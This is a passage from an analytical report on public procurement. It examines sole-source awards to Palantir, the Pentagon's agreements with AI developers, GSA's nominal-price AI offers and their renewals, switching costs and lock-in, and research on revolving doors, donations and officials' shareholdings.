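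The ministry's legal argument varied a little over the following weeks. In a written answer of 17 February, also carried by Parallel Parliament, Pollard cited both British grounds, the lack of any alternative supplier and incompatibility. On 4 March he cited only incompatibility, along with the need for continuity. Incompatibility is easier to defend because it can apply even if other suppliers exist. The ministry declined to publish how it had considered other suppliers, calling this part of its internal commercial processes. According to Westminster Brief's *Palantir*, a minister told the House of Lords that they had asked officials the same question and been told that Palantir's platform was the only one available. Parliament therefore had to trust the ministry on the central factual claim.

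### Palantir's contracts in the United States

The US Army's agreement with Palantir largely consolidated existing business. The U.S. Army (2025) announced that it was merging 75 contracts (15 prime and 60 related) into a single agreement lasting up to ten years. Other defense agencies may also order under it, with combined orders capped at $10 billion.

Without the merger, the contracts would presumably have ended at different times, and a rival could have tried to win one of them. Now an office can order Palantir's software until the agreement expires or reaches its ceiling. It is unclear how many of the 75 contracts would have been opened to competition, so the merger may have removed fewer than 75 opportunities for rivals.

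In March 2026 the Army ordered intelligence software licenses and on-site technicians from Palantir for up to $38.7 million, committing $16.5 million immediately. HigherGov (2026), a database of federal contracts, lists the order as not competed because the government believed only one company could provide the product. That result is almost automatic once the umbrella agreement has only one supplier. Wakeman cites data showing that federal agencies have committed $3.2 billion to Palantir since 2024, roughly half of it through contracts without competition, including an Agriculture Department award for a farm data program.

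The Pentagon promised Palantir $244 million in sole-source work in August 2026 on the basis of a one-page memo headed "Funding Palantir". In it, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg instructed two senior officials to find as much as $243.9 million for the company's services until the end of March 2027, and to look for ways to keep paying for them from April 2027 to the end of 2028. He justified the funding by saying the software was helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining munitions. DefenseScoop, whose reporter saw the memo, reported in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* that Feinberg had not specified the products or where the money would come from.

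Feinberg also cited no contract and no exception to competition. This doesn't prove anyone broke the law, since a directive to find money comes before a contract award. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, acknowledged that the memo might be a deputy secretary asking for ideas, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. He added that the omission of written justifications suggested officials either did not know they were required or saw no need to repeat the requirement. The Next Web calls the memo a draft, while DefenseScoop reports that Feinberg issued it on August 4.

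A department official told DefenseScoop that such directives were "standard practice" and that the department had sent similar memos about many companies. The official said this one reflected a program called Business Operators for National Defense, which places private-sector executives in military procurement, but declined to name another company that had received such a directive through the program. Palantir did not respond to either outlet's request for comment.

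A new sole-source contract of this size would need a written justification and approval from the Pentagon's senior procurement executive. Orders placed under the Army's agreement, however, are exempt from the full-competition requirement, and the public may never see an argument for choosing Palantir.

Palantir ran the software that ICE investigators use to manage cases. Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone* reports that ICE then paid the company $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a deportation tool built on that software, by modifying the existing contract. When ICE needed a new version of the case system, it planned to use Palantir again without competition.

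ICE did survey the market, holding an industry day, receiving more than fifty responses to a request for information and watching demonstrations of commercial products. Palantir promised a working system within ten months, while competitors were estimated to need 18 to 24 months, too long to meet a September 2026 deadline. Palantir's shorter timeline may partly reflect a better product, but part of it must come from already running the old system, and a buyer who sets the deadline can't easily tell how much each contributed.

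In October 2026 ICE canceled another competition, this one for a contract to support the system that tracks visa screening, and decided to move the system to Palantir's Foundry platform. According to Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, ICE had expected to spend $5 million to $10 million on the five-year contract. Its five-page justification gave no cost or schedule for the move and no evaluation to support its choice of Palantir. The current contractor, Steampunk, received $1.65 million to keep the old system running for up to two years. Kimery (2026), in *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry*, noted that earlier problems with screening and data transfer remained unresolved. In 2022 inspectors found that 13 of 120 sampled visa files did not adequately support the analysts' conclusions.

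### The arguments for buying this way

The most common defense of these awards is that they are faster. The Congressional Research Service cites a Government Accountability Office finding that competitive Pentagon purchases from 2019 to 2022 took an average of 31 days from invitation to award, but high-value ones took 322 days. For a commander who needs software during a conflict, a wait of most of a year is a serious problem. Judging by these figures, competition seems to be slow mainly for large contracts, where a poor choice costs the most.

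A single platform has practical advantages too. Units that use the same software can share data without converting it, and the British ministry stressed that its system works with those of NATO allies. The Army expects volume discounts and says that buying directly removes resellers' fees. But the seller sets the price being discounted, and the Army has not published an estimate of what it would have paid after a competition, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement is cheap.

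A proven product is sometimes the safer choice. Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE branch that screens visas, spent more than $150 million building its own analytics platform, RAVEn. Inspectors who reviewed eleven field offices found that agents in six had largely stopped using it. Tang considers it sound engineering to consolidate on a working platform after that failure. The failure is a good reason to buy commercial software instead of building it, but a weaker reason to buy without competition, because an agency can limit a competition to finished products.

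### When Palantir was the one shut out

Palantir itself won its place in the Army partly by arguing that agencies shut out qualified suppliers. In 2016 it sued over the Army's plan to have a contractor develop an intelligence system called DCGS-A, citing the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires agencies to consider whether commercial products can meet their needs before they commission something new. The Court of Federal Claims agreed that the Army had failed to do this, and an appeals court upheld the decision, according to Justia's summary of *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). The Army changed its approach and Palantir won the contract. By 2026 the company had more than $1 billion a year in prime federal contracts, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir invokes its favorite law again* (2026).

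Palantir's recent disputes are with the Defense Intelligence Agency. Last year the agency tried to award a project called Prometheus without competition, after a small-business research contract. Palantir protested that the agency had not properly checked what was on the market, and the agency backed down. On July 20, 2026, Palantir protested again, over the agency's plan to have a contractor build a custom research and analysis platform called ASTRA. Four days later the agency withdrew the request for bids to review its strategy, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push*. In August GAO listed a Palantir protest against the agency as dismissed, without naming the purchase.

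Palantir has also challenged the agency over MARS, which has been in development for eight years and is meant to replace a Cold War-era database. Palantir's filing, which Axios obtained, argues that the agency is wasting money and breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product. An agency spokesperson said that MARS used mostly commercial software and that the agency was committed to buying commercial products as far as practicable. A senior national security official in the Trump administration told Axios that any company that wants to compete should get a fair chance.

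Palantir's legal argument is reasonable, because an agency that requires custom software can exclude finished products as effectively as one that names a brand. But the same principle counts against Palantir where it is the current supplier. The 1994 law favors commercial products in general, and several companies sell data platforms, so a preference for commercial software is not a reason for the Army or ICE to stop comparing them.

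### The Pentagon's agreements with four AI companies

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, are other transaction agreements, unlike the Palantir awards. The department must by law use competition for these "to the maximum extent practicable", a looser standard than full and open competition, and the acquisition rules on written sole-source justifications don't apply.

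OpenAI's agreement came in June. The Pentagon said in its contract announcement that the company would develop prototype AI capabilities for warfighting and administration. The Pentagon committed about $2 million at signing, about 1% of the ceiling. In July it announced the other three agreements and said the companies would help it develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. It did not specify the tasks or the number of users.

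The July announcement did not explain how officials had compared these four companies with other developers, so the degree of competition before the awards is hard to judge. With four suppliers, the department can at least compare them afterward. It also had other firms to turn to when Anthropic lost its Pentagon work. An appeals court has since backed that removal, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

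The largest risk to competition comes after the prototype. If the Pentagon chose a company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the law lets it award a follow-on production contract without another competition. A trial worth a few million dollars can lead to a far larger contract, even though rivals could compete only for the trial. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the Government Accountability Office found the department does not systematically track how many prototypes lead to such contracts. The department's spending through other transaction agreements, the type used for these prototypes, rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024.

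### How common these awards are

In the United States, contracts awarded without competition made up 14.8 percent of federal awards by number in the first half of 2026, up from 12.6 percent a year earlier, according to Wakeman. The Congressional Research Service found that they made up 35 percent by value in fiscal 2025. If the two sources classify contracts in the same way, uncompeted contracts are much larger on average than competed ones.

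Neither figure includes single bidding, in which a competition draws only one offer. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2010 that such competitions accounted for about 13 percent of federal contract spending. The figure is old, but it shows how much spending can count as competitive without a rival bid.

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, reported in 2023 that the share of public procurement procedures in Europe with only one bidder rose from 23.5 percent in 2011 to 41.8 percent in 2021. The average number of bidders fell from 5.7 to 3.2 over the same years. Buyers awarded contracts directly in about 16 percent of the procedures that member states reported in 2021. The auditors found no sign that the EU's 2014 reforms had reversed the decline in competition, and they criticized the European Commission and national governments for making little use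 of the data to find its causes.

These European figures cover all kinds of purchases, so they can't show whether AI contracts are more or less competitive than others. But they are a reason not to treat an open tender as proof of competition.

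## Low first prices and the cost of leaving a supplier

The British Ministry of Defence defended its direct award to Palantir partly by citing the cost of replacing the system. A supplier that expects this reasoning from customers has a motive to sell the first contract cheaply. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI offered their AI products to US federal agencies for about a dollar or less. Whether those offers were bargains depends on what agencies pay afterward, which depends on how hard it is to leave.

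### A free year and the bill that follows

A switching cost is everything a buyer must spend or lose to move to another supplier, from converting data to retraining staff. At renewal, a sensible buyer compares the current supplier's price with a rival's price plus the cost of moving. The current supplier can therefore charge up to

rival's price + switching cost

without losing the customer.

Suppose the first year of an AI service would normally cost an agency $10 million, and the supplier gives it away. By the second year staff use the service far more, and a rival would charge $50 million for that much use. Moving to the rival would cost another $12 million, so the current supplier can charge $62 million. If the agency had signed for both years at market prices, it would have paid $10 million and then $50 million, which is $2 million less in total.

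The rival's $50 million is in both totals, so it cancels out. A free first year is a bad deal whenever leaving costs more than the price the supplier waived. Here, leaving costs $12 million and the waived price was $10 million. Growth in use doesn't change that comparison directly, but a free year encourages heavy use, which usually makes leaving more expensive.

Now suppose the agency had insisted on data and software it could take elsewhere, and this cut the cost of moving to $3 million. The supplier could then charge at most $53 million in year two, so with the first year free, the two years together would cost at most $53 million. But the supplier would have much less reason to give the first year away, because it would forgo $10 million and could recover only $3 million. If it were willing to forgo only what it could recover, it would charge $7 million in the first year, and the total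 would be $60 million again.

| | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices in both years | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| Free first year, moving costs $12 million | 0 | up to $62 million | up to $62 million |
| Free first year, moving costs $3 million | 0 | up to $53 million | up to $53 million |
| Smaller first discount, moving costs $3 million | $7 million | up to $53 million | up to $60 million |

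A buyer who can leave easily should therefore expect smaller initial discounts. In return, it is protected if its forecast is wrong, for instance if moving turns out to cost $30 million, and it can switch when a better product appears. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer explain in their 2007 survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, that firms compete for new customers because they expect to profit from them later. This early competition can in principle return all of that profit to buyers, but Farrell and Klemperer judge that lock-in more often softens competition and favors established firms.

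Government buyers have extra reasons to be cautious about a free first year. The official who accepts it gets the credit, but the renewal may come out of a successor's budget. The offer also keeps out firms that can't afford to match it. A commentary in SC Media makes this complaint about OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating government-wide prices, and warns that agencies may face "budget cliffs" when the discounts end.

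The formula gives only the most a supplier can charge. A supplier may ask for less because it wants other agencies as customers, and a rival may pay part of the moving cost to win the account. Suppliers can also have innocent motives for low prices. Chiou and Kifer (2022), in *The Price of Free*, point to clear pro-competitive reasons for charging nothing. An office that can't judge an AI tool from a brochure will learn a good deal by using it for a few months.

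### What makes an AI supplier hard to leave

Data is often the biggest obstacle to changing suppliers of older administrative software. A benefits system may hold decades of records in its supplier's own format, with other programs reading from it every night. A data platform like Palantir's has the same problem, but a chat assistant holds little that an agency would need to move, mainly saved conversations and uploaded documents.

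Connections to other systems are also less of an obstacle to replacing a language model, as long as the agency uses it simply. Models take in text and return text, so an agency can often replace one with another by changing a few settings, especially if it buys through a cloud company that sells several. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude through both Amazon's and Google's clouds. Switching is harder when an agency builds on a supplier's own tools for letting the model search files or fill in forms.

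Prompts, the written instructions that staff give a model, are mostly plain English, so a rival's model can read them. Agent workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps, depend more on how a particular model behaves. A replacement might skip a step or format an answer in a way that breaks the next step, so the agency has to retest every workflow. But suppliers regularly retire old models, so customers who stay also have to do some of this retesting.

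Staff habits may matter more than any of these. Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, argues that the cheap offers may not create traditional technical lock-in but have already created behavioral lock-in. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes her as saying she would "weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her own projects. The same article cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 percent of government professionals reported using AI tools their organization had not approved. Staff may therefore keep using a favorite tool after their agency takes it away.

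Security approvals are about as burdensome for AI as for other software. Agencies can't realistically switch to a rival until it has the right authorization. Even switching between one company's products can mean waiting for authorization. In October 2026 Claude had FedRAMP High authorization, the level for the most sensitive unclassified civilian work, through several channels, while Anthropic's ordinary enterprise product was still seeking the lower Moderate level.

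The loss of in-house skill is probably the only obstacle to changing suppliers that AI makes worse than older software did. Staff who stop drafting letters or reading claims may lose the ability to do it well. That makes an agency dependent on AI tools in general more than on one seller, so by itself it doesn't let the current supplier charge more than its rivals. The supplier can charge more if the agency also loses the people who could test a rival's model.

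AI can also make older systems easier to leave. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes a state developer who moved nearly 900 API methods, the functions through which programs call one another, to a new framework in two days instead of the planned month. Anthropic chose the example, so it doesn't show what is typical, but cheaper rewriting would weaken the argument that an agency must keep a system because rebuilding it costs too much.

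### Evidence from software and cloud

In *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?*, Shane Greenstein (1993) studied how US agencies chose mainframe computer vendors. An agency was likely to return to its current vendor even after Greenstein accounted for other reasons the two might suit each other. Compatibility with the machines it already owned also affected its choice. These findings concern which vendors won contracts and do not show that agencies overpaid.

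Kang and Miller found only a small price gap between competed and uncompeted US technology contracts, which is a reason not to assume large overpayments. However, lock-in would cost the most on contracts too large to be in their data. The European Commission's *Against lock-in* (2013) found a larger gap in Europe, estimating that IT tenders with twice as many bidders had prices about 9 percent lower. It extrapolated from this correlation to estimate that common standards could save public bodies around €1.1 billion a year, but easy projects may both attract more bidders and cost less.

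The strongest recent evidence on cloud computing comes from a market investigation that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the UK market for basic cloud services and that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed supplier in a year. It blamed this low rate of switching on technical differences between the clouds and on "egress fees", which suppliers charge customers for moving their data out. It also concluded that Microsoft's licensing terms for its own software put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage.

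These findings cover the whole British market, including both businesses and government. The authority identified fees and technical barriers that make leaving expensive, so such a low switching rate is hard to explain by customer satisfaction alone.

GAO reported in November 2024 that officials at five of the six US agencies it examined had encountered restrictive licensing practices that raised the cost of their cloud work or narrowed their choice of provider.

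The closest precedent for the AI offers also comes from Microsoft's government business. After a White House meeting in 2021, the company promised $150 million in services to help federal agencies improve their security, and its consultants installed upgraded products that agencies could use free for a limited period. ProPublica reported in November 2024 that former Microsoft employees described the plan as a way to shut out competitors, because leaving after the trial would be costly and cumbersome. Microsoft replied that its sole goal had been to support an urgent government request and that agencies were free to work with other vendors. Both accounts may be true, since a company can respond to an urgent request in a way that also serves its own interests.

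Large software renewals can look more competitive than they are. In 2023 NHS England agreed to spend about £774 million over five years on Microsoft's office software through a reseller called Bytes. Several resellers can bid for such a contract, but they all sell Microsoft's product, so the competition affects the reseller's margin much more than Microsoft's price.

### The dollar offers of 2025

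On August 6, 2025, GSA announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Less than a week later, it got the same nominal price for Claude. That deal covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch, and GSA (2025) called it the first of its kind. Google charged less, at $0.47. In September, xAI offered a price of $0.42, in a deal that GSA (2025) described as having the lowest price and longest duration up to then.

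US procurement rules use the term "buying-in" for offering an artificially low price to win a contract and then recovering the loss from the same customer. According to the summary in SamSearch's *FAR 3.501-2*, contracting officers must act to keep suppliers from recovering such losses through change orders or through follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis", but the rule doesn't forbid a low price.

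The duty to stop a supplier from recovering its losses covers only contracts subject to cost analysis. Officials usually judge the prices of commercial products, such as chatbot licenses, by comparing them with market prices, without examining the seller's costs. The duty therefore has little force for the kind of purchase OneGov encourages.

The rule also urges agencies to reduce the opportunity for buying-in, chiefly by getting prices for later years in advance. The first AI offers largely left those prices open. According to FedScoop, the reseller Carahsoft told Gemini customers that they "must renew at a per user price" and ChatGPT customers that renewal would depend on the number of users. Its page for Claude gave no indication of renewal prices. The wording of the rule may change soon because the government is replacing the acquisition regulation part by part, as a proposed rule in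 the Federal Register explains.

Tillipman argued against the offers in a March 2026 article. She said a nominal price makes the purchase seem exciting and low risk, while the costs of running the product and depending on it come later. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote, and she urged them to secure terms while they still could. She considered GSA's bargaining position strongest before adoption, as in the two-year example above.

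Ask Sage, a small Virginia competitor that sells generative AI to government, protested to GAO in August 2025 against the ChatGPT deal and then the Claude and Gemini deals. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) lists the company's complaints, which included security failings, evasion of competition rules and the risk of lock-in.

GAO dismissed the ChatGPT and Claude protests on December 18 without deciding whether their claims were true. In the ChatGPT decision, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GAO explained that it generally does not review changes to existing contracts, and GSA had created the $1 offer by changing the price list in its contract with Carahsoft. GAO makes an exception for changes that go beyond a contract's original scope, but only an actual or prospective bidder may invoke it. Ask Sage could not, because it sold its products through Carahsoft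 and was therefore a supplier to the bidder.

The outcome leaves a gap in the protection of competition. Carahsoft's contract covered products from more than 300 companies, and any of them might lose sales when the price of one product drops to a dollar. Because they were only suppliers, none of them could have challenged the price change this way.

### The renewals

GSA officials never promised that the prices would last. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs its Office of IT Products, said in August 2026 that they would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). On September 10 GSA announced the first renewal, which gives agencies 50 percent off OpenAI's usage prices from October 1, 2026, to the end of 2028, with no minimum order. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI also waived its monthly license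 fee of $15 per user.

Anthropic followed on October 27 with 40 percent off, also without a minimum, and GSA lists that discount as running until January 2029. Google instead kept its $0.47 price and extended it twice, most recently to February 28, 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). The offers from xAI and the AI search company Perplexity, which charges $0.25, run until March 2027.

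So agencies did face a price rise, at least from the two companies that have renewed on new terms. Half price for every token is far more than a dollar for a year. GSA (2026) describes the agreement as "stable, discounted pricing", but its announcement gives only a percentage and no price per token. OpenAI sets the list price, and if it raised that price, the agency's bill would rise too.

Growth in use could affect an agency's bill more than the discount. Anthropic says usage in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. At 40 percent off, twenty times the use costs twelve times what the original use would have cost at full price. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites the research firms Gartner and Forrester on how hard such bills are to predict. Forrester's analyst notes that a small group of heavy users can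 account for much of the cost, so an agency may exceed its budget because the tool is popular.

The terms are nevertheless better than one would expect if OpenAI and Anthropic thought they had captive customers. Agencies don't have to commit money in advance and can buy less if they are unhappy. The pricing formula suggests one reason. As long as Google and xAI charge under a dollar, OpenAI can't charge an agency much more than it would cost that agency to switch. According to Graves in *OneGov Evolution*, GSA has made a related argument to vendors, stressing how many users they could lose by raising prices.

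That restraint may weaken in early 2027, when the remaining nominal offers expire. If Google and xAI then switch to usage-based prices too, agencies will lose their cheapest alternatives within weeks of each other. Large private customers also negotiate discounts. Unless GSA or the companies disclose what those customers pay, outsiders can't tell whether the 50 percent discount is generous.

GSA's USAi service offers models from several companies, which could keep pressure on suppliers. But agencies have had to pay for it since September, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). GSA lists a platform fee on top of usage costs. An agency that already has a direct discount may see little reason to pay the fee, even though USAi would make it easier to change models later.

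### When agencies tried to leave

The government's dispute with Anthropic was also an unplanned test of how hard it is to drop a supplier. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that on February 27, 2026, the government ended the company's OneGov deal and removed Claude from USAi and the GSA catalog. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) reports that the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) both said they would stop using Claude. The article mentions a State order of just $18,960, which must have been much easier to give up than the Claude models inside the military's mission-critical systems.

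HHS had two AI suppliers almost from the start. It introduced ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 and Claude a couple of months later, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. After the ban, HHS began phasing Claude out, and its Food and Drug Administration started moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini. But in October 2026, with the $1 offer about to end and Claude evidently back in use, HHS announced that it would buy Claude without competition as an interim measure.

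HHS argued in its notice that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarization and similar functions. It described the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". Only one supplier can meet a requirement defined that way. Tillipman told Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, that the notice looked like an admission of dependence and a questionable use of a sole-source award. HHS and Anthropic did not respond to Alder's inquiries.

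The case supports the warnings, with some qualifications. HHS wanted the award only as a bridge until a competition for several suppliers, and it had shown in March that it could start withdrawing Claude when ordered to. Its officials seem more reluctant to take the trouble of leaving than unable to leave. Either would have much the same effect on the renewal price, because a supplier can charge for inconvenience as well as for technical difficulty.

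### The savings GSA claims

GSA says OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion. AI agreements that expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees account for $1.4 billion of that, or about $400 per employee. The announcement doesn't explain how GSA calculated the savings, but the figure would make sense if GSA compared the nominal prices with commercial rates for the same licenses.

Such a comparison counts as savings money that agencies would never have spent. If a department would have bought 5,000 licenses and instead received 80,000 for a dollar, it saved only the cost of 5,000. The total is also hard to reconcile with actual budgets, since it is well above the $810 million in federal AI contract commitments that Stanford's researchers counted for 2024.

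Smeltzer said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for the AI offers. At a dollar or less per agency, those orders would have brought the suppliers about $120 in total. Some reports describe the Claude offer as $1 per user, which would make the total larger but still very small. OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT through its agreements. GSA has not published how much agencies use these tools or what they would have bought without the offers.

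GSA's other savings figures have a similar weakness. GSA (2025) promised savings of "up to $1 billion" from its agreement with Amazon, and Anthropic's estimate of $1 billion for its new discount depends on how much agencies buy. In September 2025, GSA forecast that its agreement with Microsoft could save about $3 billion in the first year. A year later, GSA's total for all OneGov agreements combined was little more than half that.

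## Jobs, donations and shareholdings that link officials to suppliers

Officials at HHS seem to have kept Claude because switching was inconvenient. An official can also have a personal reason to prefer a supplier, such as a past or future job with the supplier, a donation to the official's party, or shares in the company. Researchers look for these links by matching career histories, donor lists and disclosure forms with contract records. Showing that a link exists is much easier than showing that it changed a purchase.

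### Officials who go to work for suppliers

An official who hopes to work for a supplier can go easy on it when making a purchase. After the move, the former official can also help the supplier by knowing how the agency works and still having friends there. The best-known US example of an official favoring a likely employer is Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official who later joined Boeing. She pleaded guilty to a corruption felony, and a court sentenced her to nine months in jail for inflating the price of a $23.5 billion deal to lease Boeing 767s.

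Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, used the timing of contracts to test whether firms hire officials to reward favors or to gain their knowledge or contacts. A firm's contracts should rise before the hire in the first case and after it in the second. The study covers 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 companies from 2000 to 2018. More than half of the companies had at least one former federal official in such a post.

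In the year after a firm hired someone who had recently left an agency, it was 82 percent more likely to get a contract from that agency. The baseline chance of a contract between a given firm and agency was under 3 percent a year, so the rise was a little over 2 percentage points. Hiring people who had left government more than two years earlier brought no such gain, which suggests that up-to-date knowledge or contacts matter.

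Firms were also 75 percent more likely to win a contract in the year before the hire, which fits the Druyun case. Emery and Faccio doubt that favors explain this. The increase did not come from hiring presidential appointees, who have the most power to do a firm a favor, and it was no longer statistically significant when they compared these firms with similar ones that had made no hire. In ProMarket's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025), they also note that illegal exchanges could hardly happen on this scale, so a study this broad may miss them.

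The test on presidential appointees may also focus on officials who are too senior. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) found that 14 large defense contractors employed 1,718 recently departed senior and acquisition officials in 2019. About 94 percent were mid-ranking acquisition staff, a group that includes program managers and contracting officers.

Emery and Faccio's explanation, which they call the knowledge hypothesis, covers personal connections as well as expertise. After hiring a former official, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate contracts, and the price increases they obtained from the government were 24 percent larger. This happened mainly in simple contracts, so it is hard to argue that firms hired the officials to prepare for difficult work.

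Other evidence is more favorable to officials who take private jobs. *From D.C. to VC* (Eliet-Doillet, 2025) followed more than 400 former officials into venture capital firms, which fund startups. Because strong investors may attract strong recruits, the study isolated the effect of the hires by using the 2019 federal shutdown, which pushed more officials to look for private jobs. Startups with a former official as lead investor or director received nearly $1 million more in federal awards over five years, compared with an average of $0.26 million. Awards rose mostly after the hire, and most recruits also had technical or deal-making experience.

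For one year after leaving office, former US officials may not represent anyone before their old agency, but they may approach other parts of the same department. In one study of investors that hired former officials, the investors' startups received almost no awards from the official's old agency during that year. Those awards began once the year ended, while awards from elsewhere arrived throughout. Expertise alone would not explain the delay, so some of the benefit must come from access. But most of the gain came from startups that investors chose after the hire, so former officials may mainly help investors spot products that the government will want.

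Rhombus Power, a Californian firm, sells AI software that it says predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, published in October 2026 by the news division of the watchdog POGO, reports that retired generals and former officials promoted the firm's products and made introductions for its chief executive, Anshu Roy. When one deal was in trouble, Roy wrote to Michèle Flournoy, a former Obama administration official who advised the company, asking for "help getting fully funded at SOCOM", the US Special Operations Command.

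POGO's reporter also cites military assessments and former employees to argue that Rhombus's tools often fell short of its sales pitch. In a lawsuit, a former vice president has accused the company of exaggerating what its products could do. Rhombus replied that an outside law firm had found no evidence to support the accusation. The emails show that the company asked well-connected people for help, which is legal, but not that the help decided an award. At least some military officials resisted, warning Rhombus several times to stop going around contracting staff.

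### Donations to parties and candidates

A donation might buy a firm a contract outright, or access to officials that its competitors don't get. Economists try to detect either effect by studying moments when the party a firm has supported gains or loses power.

In 2008, the Czech Social Democrats won the governorships of all 13 regions, 12 of which the Civic Democrats had held. In *Political Donations and the Allocation of Public Procurement Contracts*, Titl and Geys (2018) matched regional contracts from 2007 to 2014 with the donor lists that Czech parties must publish. After the change, regional contract revenue fell by 42 to 44 percent for firms that had donated to the Civic Democrats and rose by 48 to 62 percent for Social Democrat donors.

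Over the whole period, giving 10 percent more to the party in power was associated with 0.4 to 0.5 percent more in contracts the next year. For an average donor, that means about $550 more in donations and $50,000 to $63,000 more in contracts. A sum that small is unlikely to have bought the contracts, and the donation may just reflect a friendship between the firm and the party. The estimates of what each extra donation earned after the 2008 change are also fairly weak. The gain for Social Democrat donors is statistically significant in only three of six versions, and only by a lenient standard.

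Titl and Geys found that donors won more work only on contracts awarded under less restrictive procedures. Celis Galvez and colleagues found that reducing officials' discretion did not lower prices on Czech contracts won by connected firms. Both findings can hold, because the first concerns how much work donors won and the second concerns what connected firms charged. Stricter procedures may reduce the number of contracts awarded as favors without lowering the prices of those that remain.

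Banning corporate donations helps somewhat. Titl and Geys cite research on Lithuania, where a 2012 ban cut donors' chances of winning contracts by five percentage points relative to other firms. But firms have other ways to get close to a candidate. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026), a University of Nottingham working paper, measures two of them using close mayoral races in Brazil in 2008 and 2012. The result of a race decided by a few votes is close to random, so firms tied to the narrow loser show what would have happened to firms tied to the winner if their candidate had lost.

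| Tie to the winning candidate | Increase in chance of a contract | Increase in contract value as a share of the city budget |
|---|---|---|
| Donated to the campaign | 37% | 72% |
| Sold goods or services to the campaign | 38% | 39% |
| Owner belongs to a party in the coalition | 20% | 40% |

Brazil's 2015 ban on corporate donations affects only the first row. The second row may have an innocent explanation, since a mayor who used a printing firm during a campaign knows whether it delivers on time. But campaign suppliers gained more in sectors with more corruption, which suggests favors. Firms with any of the three ties did not add jobs or raise pay. The data don't show who else bid or how competitive each tender was, so the study can't establish whether the cities overpaid.

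No comparable study seems to cover AI suppliers. The Czech method would work in Britain, where companies can also donate to political parties. In the United States, where companies can't donate directly to federal candidates, researchers would have to trace donations from executives and spending by outside groups.

### Shares held while in office

An official who owns part of a supplier gains when it wins a contract, and may gain when a rival loses one. The evidence on AI and defense technology consists of individual cases, which reporters find by comparing disclosure forms with official decisions.

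Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was a central figure in its decision to blacklist Anthropic. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026) cites financial disclosures that listed a multimillion-dollar stake in one of Anthropic's direct competitors, and argues that he may have had an incentive to steer contracts. Anthropic's refusal to loosen its usage restrictions gave the Pentagon another reason for the decision. A disclosure form lists holdings on a particular date, so it can't by itself establish what an official owned at the time of a decision.

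The size of an official's holding also matters. Michael Obadal, a former executive at the defense technology company Anduril, told ethics officials before becoming Army under secretary that he would keep Anduril stock worth $250,000 to $500,000. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged him to sell it, according to The Intercept (2025). If a large contract raised Anduril's value by 2 percent, his stake would gain $5,000 to $10,000.

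Levinthal (2026) reports in *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* that Obadal also bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock when the company went public in June 2026. SpaceX had won a $4.16 billion Space Force deal the month before, but it has no Army contracts. An Army spokesperson said Obadal had bought the shares through a brokerage platform, as any member of the public could. The purchase looks harmless compared with the Anduril stock, because the Army buys from Anduril.

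### Executives with a role in government

Some people work for the government and a supplier at the same time. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon came within days of the appointments.

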